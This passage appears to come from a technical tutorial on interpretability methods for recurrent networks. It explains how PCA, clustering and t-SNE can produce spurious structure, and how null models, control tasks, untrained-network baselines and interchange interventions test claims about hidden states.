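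Networks can also agree because the task requires it. Any network that solves the flip-flop has to place its eight memories at the corners of a cube in the directions that control its three outputs. Qian and Pehlevan's penalised networks did this even though their memories had no attractors, so a cube in a plot of the outputs is not evidence of a shared mechanism. The standard networks differ from the alternatives in the stability of the cube's corners.

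Similarities across networks may also come from the shared method of analysis, since PCA can produce similar smooth curves from unrelated data and a loose threshold for q can turn any slow region into a set of "fixed points". Fixed points can also be the wrong thing to compare. The networks that Torre and colleagues trained to imitate hidden Markov models each had a single fixed point without noise, which did not reveal the loops they followed with noise.

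Similarity scores need reference points for the same reason. The distance between two trained networks means little without the distance between trained and untrained networks, and preferably also the distance to a network known to use a different mechanism. Qian and Pehlevan's penalised networks provide such a reference. Under DSA, the standard networks clustered loosely by the scale of their initial weights, but the penalised networks were much further from these clusters than the clusters were from each other.

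A mechanism doesn't have to recur across networks to be real. If one flip-flop network stores its memories in oscillations and 40 others use attractors, oscillations still correctly explain that one network. The evidence for such an explanation has to come from that network's hidden states and weights. Agreement across networks matters for claims about what a task or training procedure tends to produce.

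## Patterns produced by projection and clustering

PCA can draw a smooth, orderly curve from a random walk, a process that adds an independent random step to its position at every moment. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for long walks in spaces with far more dimensions than the walk has steps. For n steps with an average squared length of 1, the result is:

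```
share of variance in component k       =  6 / (π² k²)
position along component k at step t   ≈  √(2n) / (πk) · cos( πkt / n )
```

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. A plot of the first two retains 76%, so an analyst could easily mistake a process in 10,000 dimensions for a two-dimensional one.

A curve whose two coordinates are both cosines is a Lissajous curve. Let θ = πt/n, which rises from 0 to π during the walk. The first coordinate is proportional to cos θ and the second to cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so the second is a quadratic function of the first and the plot is a parabola. Plotting the third component against the first gives an S-shaped cubic.

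The cosines appear because two random steps in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If every step has length 1, the dot product of the positions at steps s and t is close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. The plotted coordinates depend only on these dot products, so all such walks give nearly the same picture. Positions far apart in time differ most, so the slowest cosine has the most variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match with the theory.

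In the blog post *The purposeful drunkard*, Vaintrob plots random walks in different numbers of dimensions. A walk in 5 dimensions still looks random, one with 250 points in 25 dimensions begins to look deliberate, and walks in 100 and 500 dimensions form clean curves. Vaintrob had once seen similar curves when plotting a program that takes noisy steps through a network's weights. The program appeared unbiased on every large-scale measurement, but the plots convinced Vaintrob and a colleague that it must be drifting in some hidden direction.

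A commenter on the post argues that the first component's share of the variance stays at or above 61% even when the steps far outnumber the dimensions. This is true on average, because chance differences between directions give the first component more variance in a small space. A large first component is therefore weak evidence of structure in a single trajectory of a 16-unit network, even if the curve is too noisy to look like a parabola.

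A longer recording can help distinguish this artefact from a genuine rhythm. The cosine for component k has a period of 2n/k steps, so doubling the length of a random walk doubles the period of its curve, whereas a network with a genuine rhythm keeps the same period and completes more cycles. Another test is to compute the components from one sequence and project a second sequence onto them. For independent random walks with equal noise in each of 100 dimensions, two components computed from one walk capture only about 2% of the variance of another.

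A Lissajous curve can be meaningful. Another commenter on Vaintrob's post suggested that when a process develops in stages, the turning point of the second component tends to fall at the midpoint of the process. The commenter had only partly proved this and advised caution. An analyst would need separate evidence, such as a change in the network's error, to show that something happened at the turning point.

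### When hidden states resemble a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were studying plots of a network's weights during training. In ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, the component variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. A hidden state can behave similarly while the network reads a single sequence. If an LSTM's forget gates stay near a value f and it writes unpredictable amounts into its cell state, the update is a random walk with decay:

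```
c(t) = f · c(t−1) + ξ(t)
```

At f = 1 this is an ordinary random walk, and at f = 0 the successive cell states are independent. For values in between, the decay balances the noise after about 1/(1 − f²) steps, which is about 5 steps for f = 0.9, 50 for f = 0.99 and 500 for f = 0.999. After that, a cell state with many dimensions keeps moving but stays at a nearly constant distance from zero.

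Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated such walks for 1,000 steps. What matters is roughly the number of steps multiplied by 1 − f, which gives the equivalent values for shorter sequences:

| Steps × (1 − f) | f for 1,000 steps | Equivalent f for 100 steps | Component plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | almost identical to those of a random walk |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 | visibly different |
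| 10 | 0.99 | 0.9 | more different |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0 | unrecognizable |

In the second row, the first component of a walk that starts at zero still accounts for about 46% of the variance. Variengien and Hinaut's random reservoir is close to this row, since its units keep 95% of their old value at each step and a 16-word sentence gives 16 × 0.05 = 0.8. A smooth arc in a plot of one sentence would therefore be weak evidence of how the reservoir handles language.

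The full theorem rarely applies to a small network, because it requires random steps in far more directions than there are steps. If an LSTM reads four symbols and has nearly constant gates and weak recurrent weights, its cell state takes only four kinds of step, which vary in at most three directions. With two symbols, the steps vary in only one direction, so the cell state moves along a line apart from a steady drift, and a PCA plot can show a line before the network has learned anything.

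Pooling many sequences greatly weakens the random-walk effect. If 1,000 independent walks in 100 dimensions have equal noise in every direction, no component of the pooled data should hold more than about 2% of the variance. Maheswaranathan and colleagues pooled 1,000 reviews, which strengthens the case for the line attractor they found in sentiment networks. Two or three components held about 90% of the variance in their data, not far above the 83% that three components hold for a single random walk. Word effects that vary in only a few directions could still concentrate the variance in pooled data, so their comparison with an untrained LSTM remains necessary. Averaging the hidden states over all sequences at each step produces a single trajectory, which removes the benefit of pooling.

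### Smooth signals and false oscillations

Other slow signals also produce wave-like components. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023), which found oscillating components in data that were merely smooth or contained the same signal at shifted times. PCA of smooth images also gives wave patterns. For physical systems on a regular grid that look statistically the same from every grid point, *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) connects the components to the waves of a Fourier analysis. *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2020) warns of a related problem in economics, where spurious relationships can appear among series that are random walks or close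 to them.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how a single bump of activity produces extra components. Suppose every unit follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), multiplied by its own constant. The activity then varies in one direction, and PCA finds one component. If unit i has a small time shift τᵢ, a Taylor expansion gives:

```
yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)
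```

The shifts add a second direction, in which the activity follows the slope of the bump. The slope z′ is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so plotting z′ against z gives a loop that starts and ends at zero, even though no unit oscillates. A recurrent network can easily produce such shifts, since a signal takes at least one step to pass from one unit to another.

Researchers often look for loops with jPCA, a variant of PCA that searches for planes in which trajectories rotate. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* used jPCA to find strong rotations in a trained recurrent network, and attributed them to units becoming active one after another. Dyer and Kording say jPCA can find rotations that don't exist, citing *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (Lebedev,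 Ossadtchi and colleagues, 2019). To check this directly, researchers can shift each unit's activity so that all the units peak together. If the loop disappears, the delays between their peaks produced it. Those delays may still matter to the computation, but the network doesn't need an oscillator to produce them.

### Shuffled data and surrogate data

A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* proposes a permutation test: shuffle the data many times to break their correlations, run PCA on each shuffled copy, and check whether the original eigenvalues are unusually large by comparison. The test resembles parallel analysis, which SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, teaches as one way to choose how many components to keep.

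The result of a shuffle test depends on what the analyst shuffles. Reordering whole hidden states in time does not change the result, because PCA ignores their order. Shuffling each unit's values separately breaks the correlations between units, but it also destroys the smoothness of each unit's activity over time. For 100 units and 1,000 steps, the first component of the shuffled data would explain only a few per cent of the variance. The first component of a random walk would explain 61% or more, so an unstructured walk would pass this test. The test rules out data with no memory, which nobody expects a recurrent network to produce.

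Shuffling suits observations that have no time order. For example, *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning* applies PCA to sets of three input parameters that gave a simulated neural circuit the right amplitude. Each row is a separate set of parameters, so shuffling 10,000 times tests whether the parameters vary together without destroying any smoothness.

For hidden states, a better null is a simulated random walk with decay. The analyst estimates how much of its value each unit keeps from one step to the next, and the covariance of the remaining changes. The analyst then generates the same number of artificial sequences, with the same lengths, decay and covariance, and repeats the whole analysis on them. Alternatively, the analyst can shift each unit's recording in time by its own random amount, like the shifted labels in the search for single units, although wrapping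 the end around to the start adds a jump.

Neuroscientists needed similar controls for recordings of many neurons under several experimental conditions. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains that shuffling across time points keeps the data's dimensionality but loses its smoothness, while shuffling across conditions does the opposite. In *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017), Elsayed and Cunningham addressed this by generating surrogates, which are artificial data sets that keep several simple features at once. *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* (Li, 2018) lists these features as single neurons' responses to the conditions, correlations over time, and correlations between neurons.

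The same method can handle a network's hidden states if they form a block of steps × units × input sequences. For 20 steps, 16 units and 50 sequences, the block has 16,000 entries. With z for the entries after subtracting the average for each step, unit and sequence, the three covariance matrices, following *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, are:

```
between steps i and j:       Σ over units k, sequences c    z(i,k,c) · z(j,k,c)
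between units i and j:       Σ over steps t, sequences c    z(t,i,c) · z(t,j,c)
between sequences i and j:   Σ over steps t, units k        z(t,k,i) · z(t,k,j)
```

The method finds the highest-entropy (most random) distribution whose expected means and covariances match the data, and draws surrogates from it. The study of auditory cortex used three versions. Type T keeps the means and the covariances over time, type TK also keeps the covariances between units, and type TKC keeps all three sets.

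A pattern that requires more than these features should be stronger in the original data than in the surrogates, as *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains for rotations. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared rotations in the original data with those in 1,000 surrogates. Rotations that were significant in the full population of neurons were no longer significant when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle or movement signals. A 7-unit network could therefore fail this test because it has too few units, even if its activity does rotate.

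Passing the test doesn't prove that a network contains an oscillator. The surrogates preserve the covariances between steps and between units, but not the connection between particular units and particular steps. A bump of activity that reaches different units at different times depends on that connection, so it could pass the test without any unit oscillating.

### Groups in data without groups

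k-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, and they can account for most of the variance even if the data have no gaps. Suppose hidden states lie evenly along a line, as they might on a line attractor. The best division into k groups cuts the line into k equal pieces, and the variance within each piece is 1/k² of the total. Two groups therefore account for 75% of the variance, three for 89% and five for 96%. An analyst might name three such groups "negative", "neutral" and "positive" although the network keeps a continuous total. The division would also be stable across random starts, so stability does not show that the groups are separate.

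One null model for clustering is a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states. The analyst runs k-means on both and compares how much variance the groups account for. Two groups account for 64% of the variance in a Gaussian spread along one direction and 75% in an evenly filled line, so data can exceed the null without containing separate clusters. The analyst therefore also has to check for a gap, by projecting new hidden states onto the line between two cluster centres and plotting a histogram to see whether the space between them is nearly empty. *Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction* made a similar check on neurons. The neurons' scores on the main components had single peaks and no obvious clusters, so the researchers sorted the neurons by explicit rules instead.

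Even a real gap between groups of states doesn't show that training created the groups, since contraction can separate them before training. Failure to find clusters is equally weak evidence that a network has no discrete states, because k-means missed linearly separable states in many of the networks Muškardin and colleagues studied.

### Distances in two-dimensional maps

Any two-dimensional projection of high-dimensional data distorts it, and the type of distortion depends on the method. PCA uses only the covariance matrix. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and a line drawing of a dinosaur, which all have the same principal components.

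t-SNE, another popular method, tries to keep neighbours together. It converts distances into probabilities in both the original space and the map, then moves the map points yᵢ to reduce the mismatch:

```
original space:  p(j|i) ∝ exp( −|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ² )
map:             q(ij)  ∝ 1 / ( 1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|² )
mismatch:        Σ p(ij) · ln( p(ij) / q(ij) )
```

Here p(ij) is the average of p(j|i) and p(i|j), divided by the number of points. The method chooses the width σᵢ for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. Dense and sparse groups can therefore look similar in size on the map, which removes information about density. Placing close neighbours far apart (p = 0.01, q = 0.0001) adds 0.046 to the total mismatch, while the reverse error (p = 0.0001, q = 0.01) contributes almost nothing directly. The distances between separate groups therefore have little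 meaning, and a small effective number of neighbours can split a continuous cloud into islands.

Xie, Mudrik and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, show that different projection methods can give very different pictures of the same network. They trained a 20-unit LSTM to identify the direction of a monkey's arm movement from brain recordings, then mapped its activity over 200 epochs with four methods. Each point was one unit at one time step in one epoch. PCA and Isomap gave smooth pictures with no clear difference between early and late training, while t-SNE gave a fragmented one. Their own method, MM-PHATE, showed a split in the later time steps and epochs, which they interpret as learning that the other methods missed.

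MM-PHATE builds some of this continuity into the map. It connects each unit to itself at other time steps and epochs but connects different units only within the same step and epoch, so points from one unit will tend to form a strand whatever the unit learned. Xie and colleagues also found that the entropy of the mapped points generally rose around epoch 100, when the network began to overfit. The timing suggests a link, but the map's distortions also affect this entropy. Computing entropy from the original activations would avoid this problem, and mapping an LSTM trained on randomly reassigned movement directions would show whether the split requires learning the task.

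The safest way to check any map is to measure the claimed relationship in the original space. For Variengien and Hinaut's UMAP plot, that would mean measuring whether the LSTM's hidden states are closer together for differently worded sentences about the same object than for sentences about different objects. Their description of separate islands also needs a test for gaps in that space, because UMAP adjusts its scale to the local density. Repeating a map with other settings and random starts is useful too, but it won't reveal a distortion common to every run.

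### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain as predictive of emotion because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. The analyst runs the full analysis on a system that can't contain the relevant mechanism and checks whether the analysis still returns an explanation.

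The paper's example uses BERT, a transformer that processes text, with random weights. For 300 film reviews, the researchers tested each principal component of each layer for a correlation with sentiment. Some passed the 5% threshold, as one would expect from so many tests, and a correction for multiple comparisons would remove these. A harder case is a probe that performs well above chance on a random network because the inputs already contain useful information. The researchers therefore compare the trained network's score with scores from B randomized networks:

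```
p = ( 1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well ) / ( B + 1 )
```

They applied this test to probes for sentiment in 1,000 reviews, using 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. Another experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The control kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the network added spatial information, but the word vectors already contained much of the spatial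 information.

These experiments used transformers, but the argument applies strongly to recurrent networks, whose random versions already organise hidden states by recent input. Under the same formula, one untrained control can't give a p-value below 0.5, and an analyst needs 19 to reach 0.05. Running 100 untrained copies of a small network takes very little compute because they need no training.

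The choice of null determines what a significant result means. Randomizing all the weights keeps the architecture and the inputs, while randomizing one layer tests what that layer adds. Shuffling the labels tests only the connection between the hidden states and the labels, because the hidden states don't change. Comparison with a partly trained network shows what the remaining training added. In a recurrent network, the trained weights may be much larger than the initial ones, so an untrained control can lose information about earlier inputs faster just because its weights are small. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would keep their sizes but destroy their arrangement.

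Even when a result beats a random network, several incompatible explanations may fit the same data equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem and recommends reporting all of them when the data can't distinguish between them. The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements, which seems right for a plot that only suggests what to test next.

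### The simplest process behind each picture

Random recurrent weights can produce a spiral. A 100 × 100 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has only about 8 or 9 real eigenvalues on average. The others form complex pairs, and if their magnitude is below 1, the hidden state spirals inwards. With two units, the chance of a complex pair is about 29%. A spiral in a trained network therefore needs to be compared with the trajectories of untrained networks whose weights are about as large.

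| Picture | Dullest process that produces it | Null that tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Line | a slow cell that adds up inputs varying in one direction | untrained networks with the same forget-gate values |
| Arc or S-curve | a single random walk in many dimensions | simulated walks with the same decay, step covariance and length |
| Loop | one bump that reaches different units at different times | surrogates with the same simple covariances, then the same units with their peaks aligned |
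| Cluster | k-means dividing a continuous cloud, or a few symbols and fading memory | a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance and a check for gaps, then untrained networks |
| Spiral | random recurrent weights with complex eigenvalues | untrained networks with weights of similar size |

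## Probes and interventions, and their controls

A probe tests a more specific claim than a visualization can. The analyst chooses a variable, such as a running total, computes its correct value at every step of many sequences, and trains the probe to predict that value while keeping the network's weights fixed. Unlike a search through single units, a probe can detect a variable that the network encodes across many units.

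### Two running totals for one sum

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to compare two explanations of the same network. They trained Elman networks and GRUs with 15 hidden units to evaluate expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one number, operator or bracket at a time. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, each between −10 and 10, and the test expressions contained up to nine numbers.

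A network could reach the answer in at least two ways. In the recursive strategy, it evaluates each bracket separately. At an opening bracket it stores the current total and starts again from zero, and at the closing bracket it combines the two totals. In the cumulative strategy, it keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It doesn't need to store earlier totals, but it has to keep track of the mode, which is whether to add or subtract the next number. A minus sign in front of a bracket reverses the mode inside it, so the network must also store the earlier mode until the bracket closes.

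| Read so far | Recursive total | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|
| (5 | 5 | 5 |
| (5 − ((2 | 2 | 3 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3 | −1 | 6 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7 | 6 | −1 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) | −1 | −1 |

Both strategies end at −1, so the network's answers can't show which one it uses, but the intermediate totals differ. Hupkes and colleagues first plotted individual units of their best GRU. Two units changed sharply whenever the mode changed, but one of them had almost no weight in the readout, and the plots could not show whether other units carried the same information. The researchers therefore trained linear probes to predict each strategy's total from the whole hidden state. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and correct values was 0.95 for the cumulative total and 0.52 for the recursive total. A probe for the mode was correct 98% to 100% of the time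 on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% on those with nine.

Comparing the two correlations gives stronger evidence than either alone, because both probes had the same form and read the same hidden states. The two totals agree at some steps, including the last, where the GRU's own linear readout gives the answer, so a moderate correlation with the recursive total was likely under either strategy. A linear probe also can't easily compute the cumulative total from a plain record of the input, because it would have to multiply each number by a sign that depends on the operators and brackets before it.

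The match with the cumulative strategy was imperfect. The probes did very well on left-branching expressions, such as (((1 − 2) − 3) − 4), and poorly on right-branching ones, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). The strategy does not explain this difference, because a network that follows it needs to remember earlier modes only in left-branching expressions. The GRU's own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions. The probes' predicted total changed a little at every symbol, whereas the correct total changes only when a number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy but integrates information more gradually.

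### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a hidden state that preserves the whole input. They proposed measuring this ability by also training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears.

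In a hypothetical example, the real task is to say whether a word is a noun, and a coin toss decides each word's control label.

| Word | the | dog | saw | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun? | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Control label | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Nothing about language connects the words labelled "yes" in the last row, so a probe can learn this task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

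```
selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task
```

Suppose a linear probe labels 940 of 1,000 test words correctly on the real task and 690 on the control task. Its selectivity is 94 − 69 = 25 percentage points. A larger probe scores 960 and 930, for a selectivity of 3 points. The larger probe is more accurate, but it can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the hidden states.

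Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast in ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read text in both directions. They trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Cutting that layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but the dropout setting they report in most detail left selectivity at 4.1 points.

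### Probes on untrained LSTMs

A control task measures what the probe can memorise, but testing whether the network learned the variable during training still requires an untrained network as a control. Hewitt and Liang recount that Zhang and Bowman used this control in 2018 and found that untrained bidirectional LSTMs gave almost the same part-of-speech accuracy as trained ones. The trained networks did significantly better only when the probes had less training data. Probes also recovered the identities of nearby words most easily from the untrained networks, so the trained networks' advantage is unlikely to come from better memorisation.

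Hewitt and Liang made their own comparison with an LSTM that had random weights but received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. They tested parts of speech and dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The table gives results for linear probes on parts of speech and bilinear probes, which score pairs of words, on dependency edges.

| Hidden states | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity | Dependency edges |
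|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 79.9% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 89.7% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 84.5% |

A part-of-speech probe is only 0.3 points more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained LSTM, but its control score is 10.5 points lower. The probe can therefore rely less on recognizing individual words, and Hewitt and Liang infer that it must rely on properties that the layer acquired in training. The small difference in accuracy would not show this on its own. For dependency edges, the accuracy gap is much larger, at 4.6 to 9.8 points. A word's identity is less informative about its grammatical partner than about its part of speech, so an untrained network that mostly passes words along is less useful to the probe.

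A probe can have high selectivity even if the recurrent layer has learned nothing. The untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6 points, because its word vectors already contained much of the information and its random recurrent weights preserved it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. It also takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property, which may be true whether or not the recurrent layer has been trained.

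*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection, that random labels may not rule out all help from the hidden states. Its new probe scored 74.48% on a control task, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. Hewitt and Liang's results support the objection, because the same linear probe scored from 65.2% to 75.7% on their control task, depending on the hidden states. The control score depends on how easily the probe can identify a word from the hidden states as well as on how much it can memorise. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same hidden states.

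Each control answers a different objection:

| Objection to a successful probe | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe memorised the answers | the same probe on a control task |
| The architecture or the input already supplies the variable | the same probe on untrained networks |
| Something simpler, such as position in the sequence, predicts the variable | control labels based on that simpler quantity |
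| The network doesn't use the variable | an intervention on the hidden state |

### Control labels for small alphabets

Hewitt and Liang's control needs a large vocabulary. Suppose a 16-unit network reads only four symbols, and its hidden states form four tight clusters, one for each most recent symbol. Unless the four cluster centres lie in a single plane, a linear probe can give them any combination of yes/no labels. It will therefore score close to 100% on every control task that randomly assigns yes or no to each symbol, and even a perfect probe for the real variable will have a selectivity of about zero.

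One remedy is to group the hidden states by the last three symbols and give each of the 64 groups a random label. If the group centres are in general position, a linear probe in 16 dimensions can get every group right for fewer than one random labelling in 10,000. This control also fits the usual alternative explanation for recurrent networks, that hidden states cluster by recent input.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly adapts control tasks. Its probes predict whether a language model's hidden state from one point in a chain of reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. States from earlier in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.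 All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Position is a serious confound for counting networks. While a network reads the a's of aⁿbⁿ, the count equals the position, so no probe can distinguish the two on those steps. The analyst needs sequences in which they differ, such as ones with added symbols that don't change the count.

For a numerical target such as a running total, error is more natural than accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values ten times, trains a probe on each shuffled set, and compares the average error with the error on the real targets:

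```
error reduction = 1 − ( error on the real targets / error on the shuffled targets )
```

If the probe's average error is 1.5 on the real totals and 6 on the shuffled ones, the error reduction is 0.75. A value of zero means the probe predicts the real totals no better than the shuffled ones.

### An interchange intervention on a counting network

None of these controls shows that the network uses the variable. Ablation can show that the network depends on certain units, as it did for the LSTM units that store grammatical number. A more specific test is to change the variable's value inside the network and check whether the network then behaves as predicted.

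Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran this test on networks trained to match quantities. The network reads a number of demonstration symbols (D) followed by a trigger (T), then must produce the same number of response symbols (R) and an end marker. One hypothesis, which they call the Up-Down program, has two variables. Count goes up by one at each D and down by one at each R, and Phase records whether the trigger has arrived. The program stops when Count is zero after the trigger.

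An interchange intervention on Count takes five steps:

1. Run the network on a target sequence, such as D T R, and record its hidden state. Count is 0, so the network should now produce the end marker.
2. Run it on a source sequence, such as D D D, and record that hidden state too. Count is 3, and the trigger has not arrived.
3. Work out what the hypothesis predicts if Count changes to 3 and Phase stays the same. The network should now produce R three times and then the end marker.
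4. Replace the part of the target's hidden state that supposedly holds Count with the same part of the source's.
5. Let the network continue from the altered state, and compare its outputs with the prediction.

A swap succeeds only if every output that the hypothesis determines is correct, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed. Swapping the entire hidden state of an Elman network or a GRU makes it continue exactly as it would have after the source, which is not evidence about Count. The source and target in this example are deliberately in different phases, so a full swap would also transfer Phase, and the network would behave as if the trigger had not arrived.

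### Learning which direction to swap

The analyst still has to find the part of the hidden state that holds Count. Suppose a two-unit network mixes its variables like this, with Phase equal to 0 before the trigger and 1 after it:

```
h1 = 0.6 · Count + 0.8 · Phase
h2 = 0.8 · Count − 0.6 · Phase
```

Count then corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8), and neither unit encodes it alone. The table shows what happens when an analyst tries to move a Count of 5 from a source into a target.

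| Hidden state | h1 | h2 | Count | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Source | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5 | 0 |
| Target after swapping h1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Target after swapping h2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −0.8 |
| Target after swapping the Count direction | 3.8 | 3.4 | 5 | 1 |

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns the direction from examples. It uses an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the hidden state without changing any distances:

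```
z(target) = Q h(target)          z(source) = Q h(source)
z(new)    = first k entries of z(source), remaining entries of z(target)
h(new)    = Q⁻¹ z(new)
```

The network continues from h(new), and gradient descent adjusts Q, but not the network's weights, so that the outputs match the hypothesis's predictions as often as possible. The analyst then measures the success rate on new pairs of sequences. Because the method fits Q to the desired outcome, it needs controls for the same reason that a probe does.

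### Number variables in GRUs and LSTMs

Grant and colleagues applied the method to GRUs and LSTMs with 128 hidden units. They trained five networks for each condition on quantities from 1 to 20, leaving out 4, 9, 14 and 17. All the networks were more than 99% accurate. They used 10,000 swaps to fit each rotation and 1,000 to test it. For LSTMs, they swapped directions in the hidden state and cell state combined.

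They compared the Up-Down program with an Up-Up program, which counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. They also tried a map that is more flexible than a rotation because it can stretch the space and treat directions that are not perpendicular as separate variables. The table gives the success rates for two versions of the task, one where demonstrations and responses use different symbols and one where they use the same symbol.

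| Network and map | Count (Up-Down), different symbols | Demonstration count (Up-Up), different symbols | Count (Up-Down), same symbol | Demonstration count (Up-Up), same symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | 94.6% | 48.1% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| LSTM, rotation | 99.3% | 54.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| GRU, flexible linear map | 99.1% | 91.7% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| LSTM, flexible linear map | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

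With different symbols and a rotation, the test clearly favours Up-Down. This is strong causal evidence because the rotation failed for the other program. It also failed for Count in two-layer transformers trained on the same task, where only 11% to 13% of swaps succeeded. In GRUs, the success rate rose from near zero at about the same time as task accuracy, so the method did not find a usable Count before the network had learned to count.

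The GRUs trained with a single shared symbol are the main failure. PCA on one of them showed its hidden state moving along a line during the demonstrations, jumping back, and then moving in the same direction during the responses at a speed that depended on the number it had to match. Grant and colleagues wrote a third program that works this way, covering a fixed interval in equal steps, but it reached only 58.1% with a rotation. The flexible map raised Up-Down to 99.1%, though the researchers don't conclude that these GRUs have separate Count and Phase variables as the others do.

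The flexible map also fits both programs almost equally well, so it can no longer be used to distinguish them. Grant and colleagues point out that Count is the difference between the two Up-Up counts, which a linear map can express. But the flexible map can't fit every program. The interval program reached only 89.4% in the GRUs with a shared symbol and 72.2% in those with different symbols.

In a 20-unit LSTM, two units closely followed the count, and someone browsing the activations might have called them counting cells. Swapping both units gave the predicted outputs in only 39.9% of cases, compared with 82.6% for swapping a single direction from the flexible map in a network of the same size. Part of this difference may come from the architecture. The researchers identify the two units by their position in the hidden state, and if the swap left the cell state unchanged, the old count would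 have returned at the next step.

Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or when the source and target counts were far apart. A program with exact integers would not be expected to fail this way, so Grant and colleagues describe the variable as graded. Their sampling may contribute to the pattern, since both the network and the rotation were trained on small counts more often. Swaps succeeded more often in wider networks, possibly because a space with more dimensions has room for more perpendicular directions. In a small network, a rotation might therefore fail because Count and Phase share directions, even if the network uses both.

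### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

If a more flexible linear map can make a failed hypothesis pass, a non-linear map might make any hypothesis pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this under four assumptions. If a network and an algorithm give the same outputs, there is always an invertible map under which every interchange intervention succeeds. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs never produce the same hidden state, that every layer has some hidden state for each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.

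If a hidden state is unique to one input, it identifies that input. An arbitrarily flexible map can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables from it, and write them into whichever coordinates the analyst wants to swap. After the swap, the map can produce a hidden state that leads to the required output. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to supply distinguishable hidden states.

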